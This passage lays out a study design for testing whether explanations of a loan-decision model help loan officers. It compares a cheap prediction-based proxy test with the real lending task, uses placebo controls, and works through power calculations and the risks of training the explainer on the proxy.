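1. **Check that the task has room for improvement.** Take past loans that were repaid or defaulted, and estimate how well an ideal user could predict the result from the application. Have a few loan officers decide the same cases with the software's recommendation but no explanation. If they are already close to the limit, choose harder cases.
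2. **Run the cheap test on all 12 versions.** Show each version to 100 online participants, then have them predict the software's output for new applicants without explanations. Include a group that saw only the outputs, and collect satisfaction ratings as well. Repeat the test with new participants to see whether the versions come out in a similar order.
3. **Choose four versions for the target task.** Take the best, the worst and two from in between. Testing only the winner could show whether it works, but not whether the proxy ranks explanations correctly.
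4. **Add two control groups.** One sees the recommendation alone. The other also sees a placebo of similar length and tone, such as "This recommendation reflects a full assessment of the application."
5. **Randomly assign people to the six groups.** Each person decides 40 cases, including some where the software is wrong, then gives a satisfaction rating and takes the prediction test before learning any results.
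6. **Choose the main comparison in advance.** Here it is the accuracy of the top version against the placebo.

With 50 people in each group, the target test needs 300 participants, while the proxy test needs at least 1,200. If people's accuracy typically varies by about 9 percentage points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The effects in Haag's meta-analysis are much smaller and would amount to less than 1 point here. The study could detect a large benefit or a serious harm, but a null result would not rule out a small benefit.

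Few lenders could spare 300 loan officers. With 50, each officer could work under all six conditions in random order, with different applications in each. This also removes differences between officers from the comparison. But officers may remember a good explanation and use it in later conditions, which would make the controls look better than they are.

Suppose accuracy is 68% with the recommendation alone, 71% with the placebo and 74% with the top version. The top version raises accuracy by 6 points, but only 3 of those can be due to the explanation's content. With 50 people per group, the margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The lender might still adopt the top version because it did best, but the result wouldn't show that the prediction test works.

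To judge the prediction test, the lender should compare how the four versions rank on the two tasks. The rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24, so a match is encouraging but far from conclusive. The lender could add to the evidence each time it tests new versions. It should also compare the decisions of people who saw different versions but had similar prediction scores. If those who saw one version make worse decisions than the rest, Prentice's condition has probably failed, and the score is missing something that matters for lending.

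Refused applications have no repayment outcome, so even a very large study of past loans can't show whether explanations help officers recognise good applicants whom the lender used to refuse.

The lender should repeat the target test if it changes the software or starts using the prediction score to train the explainer. An explainer trained this way may do well on the prediction test but no longer help officers make better decisions, so the lender should repeat the target test on loans kept out of the training.
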